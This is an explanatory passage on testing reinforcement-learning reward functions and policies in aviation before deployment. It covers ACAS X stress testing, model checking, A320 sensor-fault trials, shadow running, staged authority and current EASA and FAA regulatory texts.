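For the flights that scored 0.2 with a loss of separation and 0.1 without one, the model predicts that an expert would choose the flight with the loss of separation about 52% of the time. If experts actually chose the other flight 95% of the time, its score would have to be about 2.9 points higher than that of the flight with the loss of separation. With nothing else changed, that would mean raising the penalty for a loss of separation from 0.5 to about 3.5. If experts always chose the flight without one, the estimated penalty would grow without limit, which suggests that they want a hard constraint and would not accept a loss of separation in return for any gain elsewhere.

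According to *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019), ACAS X's developers used experts' choices to help balance safety against unnecessary alerts. In *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020), Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard designed a way to learn the objectives' weights from such choices when there are a huge number of possible plans, as in crew scheduling. Their method keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities after each answer, so one inconsistent answer doesn't rule out the right weights. It also uses an optimiser to pick each question, which reduces the number an expert has to answer.

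The quality of learned rewards varies widely. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare rewards from five learning methods with the true rewards in three simulated movement tasks. The scores ranged from −0.01, or no agreement, to 0.88. One method scored 0.88 in one task and 0.35 in another.

Learning the weights also doesn't add missing terms. If the formula has no term for instructions, an expert's dislike of constant instructions can only distort the other weights. A neural network can learn a reward without a fixed list of terms, but people then can't read from it how much one outcome counts against another. Knox and colleagues consider blind trust in a learned reward unacceptable where safety is at stake, and suggest applying their sanity checks to it.

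### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can also write reward functions, but Muslimani and colleagues did not include tools that use them in their 2026 experiment. They left these tools out because most reward design tools, including those that use language models, have to train a policy to evaluate a proposed reward, which takes too long for someone adjusting weights interactively. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how good the rewards written by language models are.

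A designer could also ask a language model to list outcomes missing from a reward formula or to invent flights that might score too well. The designer can then calculate each flight's score to confirm whether it is too high, as with the early near collision in the 2025 reward. A review that finds no problems is much weaker evidence, because the model may have overlooked the same outcomes as the designer.

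## Testing the resulting behaviour before deployment

A reward function can pass every check of its formula and still lead to a bad policy, because training may not find the best policy for that reward and the simulator may be wrong. Testers therefore have to examine the resulting behaviour too. If the software produces a finished plan, such as next month's crew roster, they can inspect every decision before anyone flies it. A policy makes its decisions after deployment, in situations too numerous to list. Testers can sample those situations, search them for failures, or prove how the policy behaves in a simplified version of them.

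### Held-out measures

A held-out measure is one that designers keep out of the reward and use only to judge the result. If a policy's reward rises while a held-out measure gets worse, the reward is probably missing something.

The system being replaced can supply the standard for such measures, as TCAS did for ACAS X.

Koopman and Zammit-Mangion, in *Enhanced Safety Through AI*, trained a policy to control the elevator and thrust of a simulated Airbus A320. The reward depended mainly on how close the aircraft was to a target altitude and airspeed. They then tested the policy in stalls, in which the wings lose lift because their angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. In most tests they also falsified the readings from the sensor that measures this angle. The table gives average results for a policy trained without sensor faults.

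| Sensor reading | Reward | Greatest altitude loss | Time above 15 degrees | Runs that reached the target airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 277.5 | 1,364 feet | 0.5 seconds | 100% |
| Random errors | 215.8 | 1,540 feet | 0.7 seconds | 90% |
| Steadily falling | 112.8 | 1,551 feet | 35.2 seconds | 0% |
| Steadily rising | 111.8 | 1,531 feet | 35.8 seconds | 0% |

Altitude loss was almost the same for random errors as for a steady drift, but with the drift the aircraft spent about 50 times as long at a dangerous angle. A team whose only extra measure was altitude loss would have missed this difference.

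These measures also overlap with the reward, which included the target altitude and airspeed and a small term for the angle of attack. Fuel use would have been a more independent measure, because the reward had no term for it. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion compared this policy with one trained against sensor faults, which coped much better. They did not compare either policy with the A320's existing autopilot, so the results don't show whether a learned controller should replace it.

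Held-out measures lose their value if a team consults them too often. If engineers look at a measure after every version and adjust the reward until it improves, they are in effect optimising for it. At least one measure and one set of test cases should stay unused until the final test.

Good average performance in simulation is weak evidence about rare failures. If 1,000 independent simulated flights produce no loss of separation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million flights without a failure.

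### A simulator that differs from the one used for tuning

The NLR study of altimeter errors recommended separate simulations for design and approval. The second simulation should differ from the first where the first team had to guess, for example about how fast pilots react. Both simulations can still contain the same mistake if the two teams relied on the same data.

Even a small change in the test model can alter a comparison. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), von Essen and Giannakopoulou at NASA's Ames Research Center rebuilt an early version of ACAS X from published descriptions. Its table had 21 values each for the height difference and the climb rate of each aircraft. They then looked for a policy with 41 values for each that was at least as good as the original on every measure.

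On a test model that also had 41 values, the new policy met the requirement to be at least as good as the original on every measure. Its probability of a near collision was 14% lower, and it alerted very slightly less often. On a finer test model, its probability of a near collision was 20% lower, but it averaged 0.631 alerts per encounter, compared with 0.625 for the original. It was still arguably the better policy, but it no longer met the requirement.

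### Reading individual cases

In the A320 tests, random sensor errors seemed to do little harm on average. But when Koopman and Zammit-Mangion looked at individual flights, they found erratic control movements and large, fast swings in the angle of attack.

Reviewers cannot examine thousands of flights, so it matters which ones they choose. The worst flights on each measure show how badly the policy can fail. The flights on which the old and new systems differ most show what would change in service. A few flights chosen at random may reveal odd behaviour that no measure captures. In crew scheduling, an optimiser set to find the most tiring legal roster can supply cases for review.

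Such a review can show why something happened but not how often it happens. It also depends on reviewers knowing enough to recognise a good but unusual manoeuvre, such as the jet trainer's inverted recovery.

### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation rarely produces the failures that testers most need to study. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, a prototype of ACAS X had a risk ratio of only 0.28%, compared with 0.8% for TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) therefore trains a second learner to look for near collisions.

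The second learner does not control ACAS X. It chooses the chance events around it, by choosing the seed, a number that determines what a simulator's random number generator will produce. The search works as follows:

1. The simulator places the aircraft in realistic positions on course for a conflict.
2. The learner picks a seed, and the simulator moves forward one second.
3. The simulator returns the probability of what just happened and reports whether the aircraft had a near collision.
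4. A formula turns this information into a reward for the learner.
5. The learner replays the encounter many times with other seeds, keeps the best choice for the first second, and repeats the process for the next.

The aim is to find the most likely path to a near collision. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, but reinforcement learning adds rewards. The reward for each step is therefore the logarithm of its probability, because adding the logarithms of numbers corresponds to multiplying the numbers. Suppose one path to a near collision needs three events with a probability of 10% each. Its probability is 0.001 and its total reward is −6.9. Another path needs two events with a probability of 50% each and one with a probability of 1%. Its probability is 0.0025 and its total reward is −6.0, so training favours it.

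In the original formula, a path that ended without a near collision received a reward of minus infinity. This gave the learner no guidance, because a miss by 200 feet scored the same as a miss by two miles. Lee and colleagues replaced it with a large penalty that grows with the miss distance, a form of reward shaping.

To divide its effort among the seeds, the learner uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play the board game Go. At each point s it follows the seed a with the highest value of

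Q(s,a) + c√(log N(s) ÷ N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average reward that has followed this seed so far, N(s) is the number of visits to this point, and N(s,a) is the number of times the learner has tried this seed there. The second term is large for seeds the learner has rarely tried, so the learner keeps exploring, and the constant c controls how much it explores.

The method doesn't need access to the system's internal state. Lee and colleagues used the FAA's compiled program for version 0.8.5 of ACAS X, whose internal state outsiders can't read. The learner therefore returns to an earlier moment by restarting the encounter and repeating the same random seeds.

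### What the search found in ACAS X

The search found near collisions in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters and 25% of the three-aircraft ones. These figures are not estimates of risk, because the learner chose the most unfortunate events. With the same computing time, the search found far more near collisions than random sampling did.

Many of the two-aircraft cases involved bad timing. In the simulations, pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to a change. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the first delay, so one pilot was below the other aircraft when starting to climb. The system reversed its advice, but further delays left too little time, and a near collision followed 36 seconds into the encounter. In other cases, an aircraft turned sharply or a pilot initially manoeuvred hard against the advice. Almost every near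 collision required several such factors at once.

The search found a coordination failure among three aircraft. The devices on each pair of aircraft exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. In rare cases, each of the three receives conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X then gave all three pilots the same climb rate. The pilots obeyed, so the aircraft gained no vertical distance from each other and had a near collision after 38 seconds. By the study's measure of likelihood, this case was billions of times more probable than another in which one aircraft was caught between two others. ACAS X's developers already knew of the coordination problem, and Lee and colleagues reported that the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

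Few of these cases look like reward faults. Higher collision penalties might produce earlier alerts in some of the timing cases, but they would also produce more unnecessary alerts and would not fix the coordination messages.

The second learner can also exploit its simulator. Some near collisions happened because a pilot in level flight suddenly climbed or descended towards an aircraft that was about to pass. In reality, ACAS X would normally have warned that pilot well beforehand, but the simulated pilots did not react to such warnings. The simulator also had perfect sensors, and every pilot eventually obeyed the system's advice, so the search could not find failures caused by bad measurements or by pilots who ignore advice. If the search finds no near collision in an encounter, there may be none, or the search may not have run for long enough.

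Training a policy against an adversary can make it more robust. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion trained their second A320 policy this way, using another learner that falsified the angle-of-attack sensor by up to 10 degrees and earned a reward when the aircraft stalled. After such training, though, a policy's success against the same kind of fault is weaker evidence of how it will handle other faults.

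### Model checking an early ACAS X

Model checking calculates probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. The tester writes a property, such as "a near collision eventually happens", and a program works out its probability from every state of a model. The calculation includes every rare path in the model, but it is only feasible if the model is small enough.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used a simplified model with two aircraft, only one of which carried ACAS X. The model reduced all horizontal movement to a countdown of at most 40 seconds. The aircraft's heights differed by no more than 1,000 feet, and their climb rates stayed within 2,500 feet a minute. Each second, a pilot who had not yet responded to a new advisory had a one-in-six chance of starting to follow it. The model had about 4.8 million states with 21 values for each height and climb rate, and about 536 million with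 101.

From the worst starting position, the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 1,400. For pilots who always responded at once, it fell to about 1 in 43 million, so nearly all the remaining risk in this model came from slow or absent responses.

The researchers also looked for states in which the system gave no advice although a near collision was likely. They found some, mostly with the aircraft at nearly the same height and little time left. The chance of reaching such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting position.

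A third property concerned split advisories, in which the system ends an alert and then starts another. In one example, it issued an advisory to climb, cancelled it two seconds later, and issued an advisory to descend one second after that. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspected that the cost function was responsible, because a direct change from climbing to descending incurred the penalty for a reversal, whereas a brief period without an alert avoided that penalty and earned a small reward. They did not test this by changing the costs.

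The later penalties that Asmar and Kochenderfer published show how designers can close such a gap. They include an extra penalty for restarting an alert soon after ending it. As a result, a system that ends an alert and then issues the opposite one incurs more than six times the basic penalty for a reversal.

### A finer table that raised the risk

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou recomputed the policy with a finer table and the same weights, expecting better safety. Instead, the new policies alerted much less often and had a significantly higher probability of a near collision.

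The new policies scored better on the written formula, so the calculation was not at fault. With more precise information, the optimiser could reduce the penalty for alerts by more than it increased the penalty for near collisions. The designers had judged the balance between the two by looking at policies from the coarse table, so the weights suited that table. Engineers who improve an optimiser therefore need to repeat the behavioural tests even if they don't change the reward.

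As a remedy, von Essen and Giannakopoulou set a minimum standard for each measure and used a program to search for weights that met every standard. The program either finds suitable weights or proves that none exist. With finer steps for both height and climb rate, it found policies whose probability of a near collision was about 17% below the original's. Finer steps for height alone reduced the probability by about 15%, and for climb rate alone by only about 0.5%.

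They also checked the original policy with ordinary simulation, which needs no steps. From 38.8 million simulated encounters, they estimated the probability of a near collision at between 2.48 and 2.58 in 10,000. The model with 41 values had given 4.85 in 10,000, almost twice as high. Overestimating the risk is the safer kind of error, but they recommend simulation for the final comparison between policies.

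### What a proof can establish

A formal proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. In a simple invented example, two aircraft are level at the same height, and the system advises one to climb T seconds before they pass. The pilot waits d seconds, then climbs at 25 feet a second. When the aircraft pass, the vertical distance is

25 × (T − d) feet.

This is more than 100 feet whenever T is greater than d + 4. With a five-second delay, any advisory issued more than nine seconds ahead prevents a near collision, whatever the aircraft's horizontal speeds. The proof no longer applies if the other aircraft also climbs, or if the pilot takes eight seconds to respond.

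Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) analysed ACAS X with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved in which positions an advisory is safe under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They then compared the theorem with the advisories from the version of ACAS X current at the time and found cases where the two conflicted. Engineers can use each conflict to identify exactly which advisory to examine. Lee and colleagues point out that methods that analyse the system's internal workings generally have to approximate it, because the real program has too many internal variables.

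These proofs cannot show that real pilots behave as assumed, or that the property proved is the right one. For example, a system that alerted constantly could still satisfy a theorem about avoiding collisions.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the system receives live data and records what it would do, but nobody acts on its output. Designers can see how it handles missing messages, unusual traffic and other conditions their simulator left out. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest guidance, notes that it allows for such "shadow operations" to gather real-world data.

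Shadow testing works best for judging single decisions. Suppose the software would have turned one aircraft left, but the controller turned another one right. The recorded traffic after that point reflects the controller's choice. Testers can only simulate what the software's turn would have led to, so the simulator's errors affect the result again. Similarly, in a shadow test of ticket-pricing software, the software's prices never influence any sales, so the test can't reveal a spiral in which the software learns from the effects of its own decisions.

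Shadow running is also too short to show that failures are rare enough. If a trial produces 50,000 recommendations and none are dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be about 1 in 17,000.

### Granting authority in stages

After a successful shadow trial, the system can begin to influence decisions. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, describes an agent that recommends headings and altitudes. The agent is rewarded for staying on the route, keeping aircraft apart and avoiding excessive commands. In the case study's trial, the developers freeze the policy to stop it learning, and a controller decides whether to accept each recommendation.

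EASA's classification of AI systems follows a similar progression. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. The table combines these levels with shadow running. Its conditions for halting are examples for an air traffic tool, not EASA's requirements.

| Stage | What the system may do | What would halt the stage |
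|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Record recommendations without effect | A recommendation that would probably have caused a loss of separation |
| Advice (Level 1) | Make recommendations to a controller | Controllers accept bad recommendations that testers plant in simulator sessions |
| Supervised action (Level 2) | Act while a controller can override it | A controller has to intervene at the last moment, or a held-out measure falls below its old level |
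| Advanced automation (Level 3) | Act with little or no live supervision | Traffic or weather goes beyond the conditions covered by the tests, or monitoring fails |

A team should write down these conditions before each stage starts, because people easily explain away a bad result once a project has momentum. The team must also have a safe way to halt, because controllers who have handed over a task for months may no longer be quick enough to take it back without warning.

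Retraining should send a system back to the earlier stages. Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten aviation and AI experts for *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, and one warned that every round of training could create new hazards. Hayes and Skogstad report that Europe and the United States do not permit machine learning during flight. Developers can collect data on board, but they must put any improvement through development and certification again. Some of the experts thought that regulators could manage by constraining what an AI system can do. Another doubted that it made sense to certify a system in advance if it was designed to change.

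### What regulators ask for

Testers can try only some situations and must infer how a system will behave in the rest, as Wojton and Porter explained in a briefing for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's 2020 study, *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*. If testers don't know how the system makes its decisions, they have no sound basis for that inference. Adaptive stress testing finds failures in a closed system, but it doesn't show that the untested situations are safe.

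Civil regulators face a similar problem with their existing standards. Engineers develop conventional aviation software from written requirements and trace the code back to them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) explains that these standards are insufficient for AI because its development depends on data as well as requirements. Regulators and standards bodies are preparing several new texts.

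| Text | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance, not binding | Not covered |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments in September 2026 | Left for a later extension |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Consultation closed in August 2026, not binding | Covered |
| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance (2024) | Plan for the agency's own work | No specific requirements |
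| SAE and EUROCAE standard ARP6983/ED-324 | Publication planned for the end of 2026 | Not established |

The rule proposal would set general standards for systems at Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a collection of data rather than by trial and error. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a second proposal will adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation.

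Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for consultation, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. It is the most relevant of these texts for a learned flight controller, but it is a step towards future rules and is not yet binding.

The FAA has put more emphasis on learning from individual applications, and it agrees requirements for them case by case. Its roadmap separates systems that finish learning before deployment from those that continue afterwards. The standard comes from two industry standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the standard's planned date but does not cover its treatment of reinforcement learning.

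None of these texts yet requires a developer to document a reward function. Neither EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 nor the summary of its approach that it gave to Asia-Pacific regulators in September (EASA, 2026) mentions reward functions. The summary suggests that authorities ask what a system is for, what it should not do, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour in service. A developer could answer all of these questions with only evidence about the system's behaviour.

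ACAS Xa is a precedent for testing the resulting behaviour before deployment. The FAA approved a technical standard for it even though the published standard leaves out the reward function.

EASA also wants more evidence for systems that people rely on more. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. For a crew scheduler, the value of this exception depends on what the verification includes. A program that checks every roster against the legal limits would catch an illegal duty but approve the ten-hour daytime rest.

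Researchers have started to fill the gap for reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments, which are structured cases that link each safety claim to its evidence. The adapted method has six stages, from defining the safety requirements to deployment, and accounts for how rewards drive a policy's behaviour. A developer could record the reward formula and its weights in such an argument alongside the test results, so that a reviewer could check whether a change to one had made the other out of date.
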